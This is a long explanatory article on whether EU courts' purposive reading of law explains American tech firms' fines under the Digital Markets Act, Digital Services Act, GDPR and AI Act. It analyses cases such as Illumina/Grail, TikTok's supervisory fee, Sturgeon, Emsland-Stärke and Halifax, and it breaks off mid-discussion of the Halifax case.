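# EU purposive interpretation and foreign firms' compliance: the claim, the enforcement record, and the AI Act

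## What exactly is being claimed, and under which laws?

The European Union regulates large technology companies through laws that apply to any company doing business in its market, wherever it is based. American companies have paid or contested most of the largest penalties. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 it also fined Google €890 million (Digital Journal, *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury*, 2026). Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks, under the AI Act.

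A common explanation for the fines is a difference in legal culture. EU courts practise purposive interpretation, which means they read a provision in light of its aim as well as its wording and context. Many American judges favour textualism, which holds that a court should apply the ordinary meaning of the enacted words whatever their purpose. According to this explanation, American firms apply their textualist habits to EU law by looking for a gap in the wording and designing a product or contract around it, then discover that the Commission does not accept the gap. This conduct is usually called creative compliance, because it satisfies the words of a rule while defeating its purpose.

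### The versions in circulation

People who hold some form of this view differ somewhat. In his March 2024 essay *Facing reality, whether it's about Apple or the EU*, the web developer and writer Baldur Bjarnason wrote that Apple "got blindsided by the EU" because its executives had never understood the EU's purpose. He says that purpose is the single market, which the EU will not let private parties divide into territories of their own. He points out that the EU banned roaming surcharges even though most of the mobile operators that lost out were European. He thinks app stores divide the digital market in the same way, and that Apple treated its talks with the Commission as a negotiation when it could have used them to clarify its duties before they took effect.

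Bjarnason's essay does not explain how judges read statutes, so it would not help an executive predict how a court in Luxembourg would interpret a particular article. He also says the EU had been lenient with Apple for years, including over the loopholes Apple used to avoid a common phone charger. If he is right, looking for loopholes in Europe had worked fairly well for Apple, and the company had some reason to expect this to continue.

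The version of the claim closest to legal doctrine appears in *Apple's EU app rules comply with Digital Markets Act*, an early 2024 article in the games-industry trade publication games fray. It describes Apple's lawyers as reading the new law literally and narrowly. The law required Apple to admit rival browser engines but did not expressly say whether web apps must run in them, so Apple stopped them from doing so. It also required Apple to allow apps from outside its own store but did not expressly require installation straight from a website, so Apple at first allowed only rival stores. Where the text favoured Apple, on security and on fair payment for its technology, the same lawyers read it broadly. games fray expected that Apple would need only minor adjustments under a literal reading, and that its terms would be in real danger only under a purposive one.

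games fray did not think such a reading was assured. The more detailed a law is, the harder it becomes to argue that it has gaps for a judge to fill. And the harm came from the combined effect of many rules, whereas a court would want to know which particular rule to strike down. The article called the position a gamble on both sides and urged the EU to amend the law. The Commission has since declined: the European Commission's *DMA Review*, published in 2026, proposes no revision, although it records complaints about gatekeepers (the companies bound by the Digital Markets Act) sidestepping their duties and about "formalistic compliance". What matters most here is that in this account Apple's lawyers misunderstood nothing. They saw the risk and took it, which is nearly the opposite of being blindsided.

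The blunter, popular version is that Europe enforces the spirit of the law and America its letter. The American blogger John Gruber put it this way in March 2024, in Daring Fireball's *Reuters* (2024). He quoted a Commission official who had told a public workshop that the Commission wanted "compliance with the spirit of the DMA not just with the letter", and commented, "That's not how the rule of law works in the U.S."

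The remark is genuine, but it is weaker evidence than Gruber took it to be. It appears in *Apple/EU DMA Compliance Workshop whisper-generated transcript March 18 2024*, a machine-made transcript posted online by steventroughtonsmith (2024). The official then explained that companies' solutions must be effective and must give business users fair opportunities and end users a choice. She also said that the Commission would offer no legal interpretations that day. Apple's representatives did argue from the wording, saying "the text of the DMA is clear" to defend showing the browser choice screen only when a user first opens Safari. But they also said there was no single way to comply, which suggests they did not believe that the text answered everything.

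Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, tell American lawyers that the EU's court interprets a text in the light of its declared purpose. They add that recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, are therefore "vitally important", while American lawyers often dismiss legislative history as irrelevant or a last resort. The court is still interpreting the text. Nizza (2025) goes further and describes EU and American approaches to AI as "structurally incommensurable legal grammars" in pursuit of the same goals. That seems too strong if it means that one side cannot understand the other, since Kaminski and Selbst explain the European method to American readers in one paragraph, and a company with good lawyers in Brussels can presumably learn it too.

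The companies themselves criticize the Commission rather than claim to be confused. In a submission to the German parliament's lobby register, Apple blames the Commission's "extreme interpretations of the law". According to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, Apple later accused the Commission at a workshop of interpreting the law creatively. Other firms complain of "moving goalposts". Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, contrasts this complaint with a Commission spokesperson's statement that EU law is "non-negotiable" and that the police do not exempt drivers from a speed limit. The comparison is odd for an institution that supposedly cares more about the spirit of the law than the letter, because a speed limit is a very literal rule. games fray had used traffic rules to illustrate the literal reading that would save Apple.

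Gruber has since taken a harder line, denying in Daring Fireball's *What Is the Point of the DMA?* (2026) that the law has any purpose beyond bureaucracy and fines. But Article 1 of the DMA gives its purpose as "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector". That purpose is so broad that people can honestly disagree about whether, for example, a 5 per cent commission on apps sold through a rival store defeats it. A company therefore cannot tell what the law allows just from knowing that courts interpret it by its purpose.

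### Four propositions

Put together, these versions make a chain of four propositions, and the popular explanation needs every one of them.

1. EU courts read law by its purpose, and courts in the firms' home countries read it by its text.
2. Looking for loopholes therefore fails more often in the EU than it does at home.
3. Foreign firms do not foresee this.
4. That error, and not something else, causes the breaches.

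Legal doctrine can establish the contrast between the two ways of reading, and a difference of degree might be enough. Testing whether loophole-seeking fails more often in Europe requires comparing outcomes there with outcomes elsewhere. If a company tries the same manoeuvre in California and loses there too, its loss in Europe can't be attributed to a peculiarity of European law.

What firms foresaw is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the advice their lawyers gave before launch, but companies seldom publish it. Their statements at workshops and in court are advocacy, written after the companies had made their choice.

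Causation is the hardest of the four to establish. A firm may misjudge EU law and still break it for an unrelated reason, for instance because the disputed practice earns more than the likely fine. The rule may be unclear to everyone, including European companies. Or the Commission may have the law wrong, in which case there was no breach to explain. American critics add a political explanation. *EU Regulatory Actions Against US Tech Companies Are a De Facto Tariff* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that the EU's digital rules fall disproportionately on American firms and work like a tariff. ITIF's *Does the DMA Intentionally Target US Companies?* (2025) is more careful, separating the law's effect on American firms from the intent behind its design and from any hostile motive. The effect is clear, since five of the seven gatekeepers it counts are American. But if the law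 mostly covers American companies, a mostly American list of offenders is very weak evidence of how Americans read statutes.

### The four laws

ITIF treats the EU's digital laws as one package, but they differ considerably in whom they bind and who enforces them, so a company's experience under one law may not predict its experience under another.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only gatekeepers, which are very large platform companies that the Commission designates service by service. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) presumes that a company qualifies if it has a yearly EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission may also designate a service below these thresholds. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that it should designate Amazon's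 and Microsoft's cloud services this way, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) lists the seven gatekeepers as of February 2025: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. Booking.com is Dutch, though its parent company is American. Each gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply with a list of duties, such as letting app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Only the Commission can enforce the Act, though national competition authorities may help it investigate. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, or up to 20 per cent if the gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach within eight years.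 It can impose a fine only if the company acted "intentionally or negligently", so a sincere but careless misreading of the law is no defence.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, advertising and the design of online services. It applies to online intermediaries of all sizes, from web hosts to marketplaces, but its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for the public. The Commission supervises them, while national regulators supervise the rest. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

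The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It also covers organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it, rather than the Commission. A company active in several countries answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment, which for Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok is Ireland. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

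The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Kaminski and Selbst describe it as a product safety law at its core: it bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk systems closely, and adds a chapter on general-purpose models that the legislators drafted later. It binds companies that develop AI systems or models and place them on the EU market (first make them available there), as well as many organisations that use AI systems. Developers outside the EU are covered too, and some must appoint a representative inside the EU. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, warns that this duty involves more than running a mailbox. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The top fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover. For most other breaches,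 including those by model providers, it is €15 million or 3 per cent. In both cases, the higher figure applies to large companies.

### From investigation to judgment

A DMA case shows the usual procedure when the Commission enforces the law. The Commission opens proceedings and gathers evidence. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, which formally set out its objections and the remedies it is considering. The company can see the file and must have at least 14 days to reply, and the Commission may base its decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer. The Commission then either closes the case or adopts a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to stop and usually imposes a fine. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. By April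 2025, the Commission had opened proceedings against three companies and fined two of them, according to Car (2025), of the European Parliament's research service. The Commission can also adopt a specification decision, which spells out what a gatekeeper must do without finding that it broke the law.

At this point no judge has reviewed the case. The Commission has investigated, accused and decided, and its decision reflects its own reading of the law. The decision binds the company, and a court challenge does not automatically suspend it. National courts may not contradict it. But authority over the meaning of EU law belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which consists of two courts. A company first asks the General Court to annul the decision, and that court can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the higher court, which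 is itself called the Court of Justice.

Data protection cases reach the Court of Justice by a different route. A company fined by the Irish authority appeals to the Irish courts, and a national court that is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the Court of Justice. Individuals can also bring about such a referral by complaining to their data protection authority and then suing it if they are dissatisfied. Kaminski and Selbst note that the AI Act gives individuals no comparable right of redress, and are therefore less sure how often the court will get to interpret the Act.

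The judges do not always agree with the Commission. On 3 June 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's designation as a gatekeeper for Facebook Marketplace, its classified-advertisement service, but upheld it for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* explains that the Commission had not sufficiently shown that Marketplace was an important gateway in its own right, partly because the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer suited the service after changes in 2023. The victory was small in practice because, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026), the Commission had already dropped Marketplace from its list a year earlier. Digital Journal's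 *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reports that in July Apple lost its challenge to the DMA's application to its operating system and app store.

Final rulings come slowly. The Commission fined Google over its Android licensing terms in 2018, under older competition law, and the General Court reduced the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal only in July 2026 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). Other disputes may never reach a final ruling. When Apple announced new terms for European app developers in the summer of 2026, the Commission welcomed them as the result of "a close dialogue" and promised to monitor how Apple applied them. Such an outcome shows what the Commission will accept, but not what a court would have required.

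## How do EU courts decide what a law means?

The Court of Justice gave its standard formula for reading EU law in *Merck*, a 1983 dispute between a company and a German customs office. Judges must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. The Court repeated the formula when a national court asked whether a directive's "minimum" cage area for hens allowed stricter national rules. The formula does not rank the three elements, which is one reason people who agree on the method can still disagree about a case.

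### Wording, context and objectives

An EU law has 24 equally authentic language versions, so even establishing what the text says takes some work. The Court of Justice's judgment in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982) gives the classic account of how to interpret it. Wool importers had sued the Italian health ministry over an inspection levy, relying on an EU regulation about animal products. The ministry replied that the regulation so obviously did not cover wool that Italy's highest court did not need to consult the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice agreed that a court of last resort need not refer a question when the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. But the national judges must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to judges in the other member states and to the Court of Justice. They must bear in mind that interpretation involves comparing the language versions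 and that EU law has its own terminology. They must also read the provision in the context of EU law as a whole, considering that law's objectives and how far it has developed at the time.

Bajčić traces the comparison of languages back to *Van der Vecht*, a 1967 case, and finds it unsurprising that a court with so many authentic texts gives literal meaning less priority than other high courts do. When the versions disagree, the Court turns to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, as it held in *Bouchereau* in 1977. In *Beyond Multilingualism*, Schilling (2010) calls such disagreements "quite common" and blames translators' errors and politicians' ruses. *Multilingualism and certainty of law in European Union* quotes the scholar Doczekalska on the resulting paradox: citizens have a right to the law in their own language, yet must read every version to apply it. A more positive view,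 found in *Multilingualism and multijuralism assets of EU legislation and adjudication*, is that several authentic texts help a reader pin down a meaning by approaching it from different angles. The Court does not compare versions in every case, but a company whose lawyers have studied only the English text has not read all the authentic wording of the law.

A term in an EU law can have a different meaning from the one it has in Irish or German law, or among engineers. This matters for technical laws such as the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of "accuracy". To a machine-learning engineer, that usually means the share of correct predictions on a dataset. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act's term is broader. They note that the same article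 uses the plural "metrics" for accuracy, and that the Commission asked the standards bodies to go beyond the statistical sense. They conclude that providers must report how well a system performs for specific persons as well as overall. They had no case law to work from, so they relied on the Act's text, context and purpose, with help from recitals and drafting papers. European lawyers generally read a new law this way before any court has ruled on it.

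Context includes the neighbouring articles, the rest of the law and sometimes other laws. It also includes the drafting history, meaning the proposals, amendments and working papers that the institutions produced before the final text. In *Illumina*, a 2024 merger case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU judges must be able to examine such papers, either on their own initiative or when a party properly submits them. According to the Court's digest of the case, one of the companies had produced papers that the lower court never saw.

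Judges find a law's objectives mainly in its recitals and opening articles. A German customs case shows how an objective helps to interpret the wording. EU regulations covered electronic converters in a housing whose exterior dimensions did not exceed 18 x 10 mm, and the German court asked whether a round housing qualified. The Court of Justice held that a round housing up to 10 mm across did qualify, although two measurements suggest a rectangle. It reasoned that the regulations set maximum dimensions without specifying a shape, and that European producers needed no particular protection from such housings. In another trade case, the Court of Justice (1993) applied the three-part formula to a regulation that gave seven named Japanese exporters their own anti-dumping rates and everyone else a higher one. It held that exporting through an intermediary did not affect how those individual rates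 applied.

The principle of effectiveness, often called *effet utile*, follows from the objectives. When a provision has several possible readings, the Court prefers the one that lets it achieve its purpose. *Ratti*, decided in 1979, is an early example. An Italian firm labelled its solvents as an EU directive required. Italy had missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and it prosecuted the head of the firm, Ratti, under the old rules. The Court reasoned, in a passage that CEEMC (2014) reprinted for a student moot court competition, that the directive's effectiveness "would be weakened" if people could not rely on it in court, so Italy could not hold its own failure against them. No article of the treaty stated this rule explicitly. The firm had also followed a second directive, on varnishes, but Ratti could not rely on that one because its deadline had not yet passed.

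### Why purpose carries so much weight

The founding treaties set broad aims and left much of the detail for later. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch importer challenged a customs duty under a treaty article addressed only to governments. The Court considered "the spirit, the general scheme and the wording" of the treaty, in that order, and let the company rely on the article. In *Learning from failure in 'an Integral Part' of EU Law*, Dunbar dates the Court's heavily purposive approach to those years. He adds that EU law itself comes from international treaties, which international lawyers interpret under their own rules, and that some scholars consider those rules more conservative.

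In *C.I.L.F.I.T.*, the Commission told the Court of Justice that EU legislation existed in seven languages and often reflected political compromises, so national judges should be very cautious before calling a provision clear. Legislators often pass a compromise text because each side can read it in its own way. When the disagreement later reaches a court, the judges have to choose between the readings, and one of their few guides is the aim the legislators agreed on.

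These reasons apply unevenly to the digital laws. The Digital Markets Act and the AI Act are long, detailed regulations, so the argument from broad treaties carries less weight. This gives some support to games fray's doubt that judges would find many gaps to fill. The argument from languages is stronger than it was in 1982 because the EU now has more of them, and legislators still draft by compromise.

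### A worked example: counting TikTok's users

The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them. Article 43 requires each platform's fee to be proportionate to its average number of monthly users. It also requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act. A delegated act is a supplementary rule that the Commission adopts after consulting national experts, and the Parliament or the Council can object before it takes effect.

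The Commission adopted a delegated act with a formula that calculated each platform's share from its user numbers. The act listed three possible sources for those numbers (the platform's own reports, information that the authorities had requested, and any other information available to the Commission) but did not explain how to count the users. For the 2023 fees, the Commission chose the third source. It took data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and described its counting method in an annex to the decision that set each platform's fee.

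Meta and TikTok sued separately. The General Court's decision in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) depended on which of two readings of Article 43 it accepted. The Commission argued that the article did not require a delegated act to explain how the Commission counted users, and that the annex only told platforms how it had processed the available data. TikTok argued that the method of counting was part of the methodology and therefore needed a legal basis that an annex could not provide.

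The wording alone did not decide between them. Article 43 does not mention a method for counting users, whereas Article 33, on designating the largest platforms, expressly allows the Commission to set one by delegated act. A lawyer could reasonably conclude from this difference that the legislators left a method out of Article 43 on purpose.

The General Court then read the articles together. Article 43 ties the fee to user numbers and requires the method for setting the fee to be laid down in a delegated act. Counting users is an essential part of that method, so it belongs in the delegated act too. The court also inferred from the law's general scheme and objectives that user numbers must have the same meaning throughout. It found support in recital 77, under which the Commission should be able to adopt delegated acts on counting users because markets and technology change. If the legislators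 had wanted separate regimes for designation and fees, the court reasoned, they would have provided for them "in clear and precise terms". Finally, it returned to the wording and found that a list of three possible sources is hardly a "detailed" methodology.

The Commission also objected that a very detailed method would need updating from year to year, and that it had to protect confidential company data. The court rejected these objections because the Commission had not shown that its method was too detailed for a delegated act, and the confidential data did not appear in the annex.

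On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled TikTok's fee decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union announced the same result for Meta. However, the General Court rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures, because the Commission had good reason to doubt that the platforms had all counted the same way. The judges also kept the decision in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, because TikTok still owed a fee in principle and immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision.

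A Commission spokesperson called the ruling "a purely formal correction on the procedure" (Insurance Journal, 2025). That seems a fair description of its financial effect. But eucrim, a European legal journal, summarises the fault in Meta's case as circumventing the procedure for delegated powers. Although the Commission's own rules allowed it to use any available information, it lost because those rules did not do what the Digital Services Act required.

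### Where purposive reading stops

The Court of Justice of the European Union has long held that an interpretation cannot deprive "clear and precise wording" of all effectiveness. But according to the Court's digest, it added in *Illumina* that judges may still use other methods of interpretation to clarify the exact scope of a provision that appears clear. A company therefore cannot safely rely on its own view that a provision is clear, because the wording must still be clear after judges have applied those methods.

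Recitals have less authority than articles. In *Nilsson*, a 1998 Swedish case about cattle breeding, the Court held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the law's provisions. Frohnapfel and colleagues accordingly describe a recital of the AI Act as "legally non-binding", but still use it to explain the difference between an AI model and an AI system. This is normal, because a recital can't contradict an article but can help a court decide which of two meanings the article has, and that may settle a close case.

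The Court held in *Könecke* (1984), a case about farm subsidies, that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. In practice, this rule gives weaker protection than it appears to for a company facing a fine under a vaguely worded duty. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had helped to run cartels in markets where it sold nothing itself. No EU court had ruled on a consultancy's liability when the conduct took place, but the Court held that the firm should have expected the result, if necessary after taking legal advice, because professional businesses must take special care in assessing their legal risks.

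The courts check fairly strictly how the Commission calculates a fine. When the General Court reviewed a fine on the American chipmaker Qualcomm in September 2024, it found that the Commission had added up sales over the whole infringement instead of multiplying the last year's sales by the number of years, as its published guidelines required. The Commission could depart from the guidelines if it gave its reasons in the decision, but it had not done so. The court recalculated the fine and reduced it by about 1.4 per cent, from €242 million to €238.7 million.

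A further limit is legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to work out in advance what the law requires of them. It was part of the reason for the ruling in *Illumina*, the most important recent case in which a broad reading of an EU law was rejected.

### Illumina and the Commission's merger powers

In September 2020 Illumina, an American genetic analysis company, agreed to buy Grail, an American developer of blood tests for detecting cancer early. The EU's Merger Regulation requires companies to notify the Commission of deals above certain turnover thresholds. Grail had no turnover in Europe or anywhere else (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024), and the deal fell below both the EU and the national thresholds. The companies therefore did not have to notify any authority in Europe.

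Article 22 of the regulation also lets a member state ask the Commission to examine "any concentration", meaning any merger or acquisition, that falls below the EU thresholds but affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the state that asks. Legislators originally wrote it to help countries without their own merger control, particularly the Netherlands, and lawyers still call it the Dutch clause. For years the Commission accepted such requests only from countries that had no merger law or could review the deal themselves.

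As a result, some purchases of innovative start-ups with little or no turnover escaped review at both EU and national level, as a 2016 evaluation had found. On 11 September 2020 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the Commission would start encouraging countries to refer deals that they could not examine under their own laws. Schwager (2024), in *Illumina & GRAIL v Commission*, describes this history from inside the Commission's competition department. Illumina and Grail announced their deal ten days after Vestager's speech.

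The Commission received a complaint about the deal in December and invited national authorities to refer it. France did so in March 2021, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined. None of them could have reviewed the deal under its own law. The Commission took the case in April, and Illumina went to court the same month. The companies then completed the deal during the investigation. The Commission prohibited it in September 2022, fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for completing the deal early, and ordered it to divest Grail. Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2024) points out that all of this depended on whether Article 22 allowed the Commission to take the case.

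In court, the parties took roughly the opposite positions from those in the popular explanation. According to Schwager, the Commission's lawyers mainly argued that the wording was clear and that "any concentration" meant any concentration. The American company needed the judges to look beyond the words.

The General Court sided with the Commission in July 2022, relying on more than the wording. It accepted that the clause was originally meant to help countries like the Netherlands, but reasoned that the legislators had given it a further function by keeping it in later versions of the regulation. It described Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" that let the Commission examine harmful deals the thresholds missed. This is the kind of expansive purposive interpretation that critics of the EU have in mind.

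On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber, the large panel it uses for important cases, reversed that judgment. It agreed that the wording could not settle the matter by itself, but disagreed with nearly all the rest of the judgment. The drafting papers showed no intention to make Article 22 a remedy for rigid thresholds and, as Van Bael & Bellis explain, reflected a general understanding that some deals affecting the EU market would inevitably escape advance notification.

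The context supported the same reading. Under Article 22 the Commission takes over a review from a national authority, which presupposes that a country with its own merger law could have carried it out. Another article of the regulation provides a simplified procedure for revising the thresholds, so the legislators had already chosen a way to correct thresholds that exempted too many mergers from review.

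The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Article 22 has two aims, both narrower than the one the General Court had found. It allows scrutiny of deals in countries with no merger law, and it spares companies from filing the same deal in several countries. The judges drew partly on recital 15, which refers to other member states that are "also competent" to review a deal. They also treated predictability as an aim of the regulation, saying that companies must be able to determine easily whether they need a review, from which authority and under what procedure. The Commission's reading would have made that very difficult, because a deal below every threshold in Europe could still have been referred to the Commission.

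The court's last argument was about institutional balance, the principle that each EU institution must respect the powers of the others. If the thresholds miss harmful deals, it is up to the EU legislators to revise them or add a safeguard, and member states may lower their own thresholds. The Commission could not take over the legislators' role by reading an existing article more broadly.

Three days later the Commission withdrew its remaining decisions in the case, including the fine. The victory had little effect on the deal, because opposition from American regulators had already forced Illumina to give up Grail. The ruling had more effect on other cases. Seven member states withdrew their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's acquisition of assets from the start-up Inflection AI, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Konkurrenceretlig nyhedsoversigt nr 95* (2024),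 a competition law newsletter.

The Commission still wanted to review small deals. In the medium term, Schwager planned to rely on the growing number of member states, including Denmark, Ireland and Italy, whose authorities have "call-in" powers to demand a review of deals below their thresholds. Such a country would have jurisdiction under its own law and could then validly refer the deal to the Commission. Van Bael & Bellis remark that this would respect the judgment "at least in law if not in spirit". The plan resembles creative compliance, although the Court had pointed out that member states could widen their own powers.

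### How often does purpose defeat the wording?

In most of these cases, the judges used the law's purpose to choose between readings that the wording allowed. For example, a round housing can have exterior dimensions below 18 x 10 mm, and a "detailed methodology" for a fee can include a way of counting users. Critics worry more about cases in which a court uses purpose to go beyond the wording.

The best-known example is probably *Sturgeon* (2009), about delayed flights. An EU regulation gave passengers a fixed sum in compensation for cancelled flights. Its article on delays provided for meals, hotel rooms and other help but did not mention the fixed sum. The Court held that passengers who arrived at least three hours late should receive it too, because their loss of time was similar and the regulation aimed to protect passengers. The Court drew support from a recital that mentioned long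 delays, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recitals only help to explain the articles. The airlines in the case, Condor and Air France, were both European, so being familiar with EU law did not protect them.

Scholars have described this tendency better than they have measured it. Bajčić compares the relative weight that the Court and other high courts give to purpose, but does not measure how often purpose prevails over the wording. Dunbar is more critical, arguing that the Court's case law on international treaties is uncertain and fails to treat like cases alike. But much of that uncertainty arises because the Court switches between its own purposive method and the international rules for reading treaties, often with very different outcomes. Dunbar says the Court always uses the purposive method for purely internal EU law, so his criticism does not apply directly to the Digital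 Markets Act or the AI Act.

A reliable percentage would be hard to produce because someone would first have to decide whether the wording in each case was clear, which is usually what the parties were arguing about. *Sturgeon* shows that purpose can defeat a fairly natural reading of the text, but not that it often does.

### What a well-advised firm can predict

A good lawyer in Brussels can tell a firm in advance which arguments the courts will consider, but it is harder to predict who will win. McDermott's *Illumina/GRAIL*, a law firm's note on the case, observes that the General Court and the Court of Justice used the same four methods of interpretation and reached opposite conclusions on each. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since both courts thought the wording insufficient on its own. The disagreement is still worrying, because a company can also apply the accepted method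 with care and get the answer wrong, as the General Court did.

The disagreement was quite foreseeable, though. The Commission had just abandoned a longstanding policy, so any competent adviser could have seen a serious argument for the older reading. Illumina's lawyers evidently did, because they sued within days of the Commission taking the case. They could not know the result, which took more than three years to arrive. Illumina completed the deal in the meantime, betting that it was right, and for a year that bet appeared to have cost it €432 million.

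The kind of provision probably matters too. *Illumina* and the fee cases both concerned limits on the Commission's own powers: thresholds that tell companies whether they need a review, and a procedure that lets the Parliament and the Council object. The judges gave weight to those limits, and the company won each time. None of these companies was trying to escape a duty through a gap in the wording. The airlines in *Sturgeon* came closer to that, and they lost. On this small sample, a firm has better prospects when it argues that the Commission has exceeded its powers than when it argues that a duty does not quite cover its conduct. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that a developer never releases will be hard to classify, because it concerns both a company's duties and the Commission's powers.

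A firm that wants to exploit a gap in a duty can ask what the duty would still achieve if every company did the same. If it would achieve very little, the Commission can invoke the principle of effectiveness, and the firm's lawyers should warn it of this before launch. The Court set out its method in published judgments more than forty years ago, and since *AC-Treuhand* it has been clear that professional firms must take advice where they need it. A company may be surprised by the outcome of a close case, but it is much less plausible that one with experienced EU counsel was surprised that the judges considered the law's purpose.

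## How do EU and American law treat conduct that keeps to the words and defeats the purpose?

Sometimes a company's conduct clearly complies with the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. EU law has a separate doctrine for these cases, called abuse of law, which denies a legal advantage to anyone who meets its formal conditions artificially and against its purpose. American courts have similar doctrines, mostly in tax. In tax, at least, a company that follows only the letter of the law does not fare much worse in EU courts than in American ones, although the popular explanation implies that it should.

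### Starch on a round trip

In the 1980s the European Community paid exporters of farm products a refund that helped them sell at world prices. Between April and June 1987 a German company, Emsland-Stärke, sent several consignments of a potato-starch product to Switzerland and collected the refund. Its customers were two Swiss firms that shared an address in Lucerne and had the same managers. As soon as Swiss customs had released the goods, the same transport took them back to Germany unaltered. A wheat-starch product travelled on to Italy in the same way, and the haulier billed one of the Swiss firms for a single through journey from Germany. According to the Commission, the detour was profitable because the export refund was about twice the refund for production, while import duties were particularly low.

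German customs demanded repayment of about DM 67,000 for the potato starch and DM 253,000 for the wheat starch. Emsland-Stärke had a strong defence based on the wording of the regulation. The goods had met the main condition, which was to leave the Community unaltered within 60 days. In doubtful cases the authorities could also ask for proof that another country had imported the goods, but the regulation treated goods as imported once they had cleared customs there for home use, and Emsland-Stärke had the certificates.

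The European Court of Justice's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000) accepted all of this. The company had met every formal condition, and the authorities could have imposed extra ones only before they paid. Even the Commission conceded that the regulation itself gave no ground for reclaiming the money. The Court nevertheless held that the exporter could forfeit the refund if the German court found an abuse, which has two elements:

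- **Objective element:** the trader has formally observed the conditions, but the circumstances show that the rules have not achieved their purpose.
- **Subjective element:** the trader intended to obtain the advantage by creating the conditions for it artificially.

The German court thought the facts already established the first element. The remaining element was intention, and Emsland-Stärke said it had not known what its customers would do with the starch. The Court of Justice suggested looking for collusion between exporter and importer. It added that a resale between the two Swiss firms, which the company had offered as evidence of genuine trade, could help show that the whole operation was artificial.

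The company also relied on *Könecke*, the farm-subsidy case that requires a clear legal basis for any penalty. The Court replied that repayment is not a penalty. An exporter that artificially creates the conditions for a refund was never entitled to it, so the doctrine requires only that it give the money back.

The Court read the regulation quite literally and did not interpret "imported" to exclude goods that turn round at the border. It then applied an unwritten principle, abuse of law. That principle differs from purposive interpretation, although people who say that Europe enforces the spirit of the law tend to conflate the two.

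### From starch to tax

The difference is even clearer in a case about Halifax, a British bank. A business can generally deduct the value added tax (VAT) it pays to suppliers only to the extent that its own sales are taxable. Most of Halifax's services were exempt, so it could recover less than 5 per cent of the VAT it paid. When it needed four new call centres, it routed the building work through its own subsidiaries.

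In *Halifax plc v Commissioners of Customs & Excise* (2006), the European Court of Justice considered a VAT avoidance scheme that Halifax's advisers had planned carefully. On 29 February 2000 Halifax advanced £44.8 million to a subsidiary, Leeds Development, which paid the same sum that day to a second subsidiary, County, for construction work. County hired the real builders. It was also the last day of Leeds Development's accounting period, and the company claimed back nearly £6.7 million in VAT. Leeds Development delayed its exempt transactions, the transfers of leases on the sites, until a later tax year so that they would not reduce the claim. The directors' own evidence showed that the two subsidiaries had entered into the scheme's transactions solely to avoid VAT.

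The British tax authority first argued that a transaction designed only to avoid VAT was not a "supply" or an "economic activity" at all. The Court rejected this, holding that those terms are objective and that a company's motive is "entirely irrelevant" to whether it has made a supply. The authority then argued abuse, and the Court agreed that the principle applied. Abuse requires that the transactions produce a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules, and that objective factors show that obtaining it was their essential aim. The second requirement is easier to prove than it was in the starch case, because a tax authority can point to the structure of the deal without finding out what anyone was thinking.

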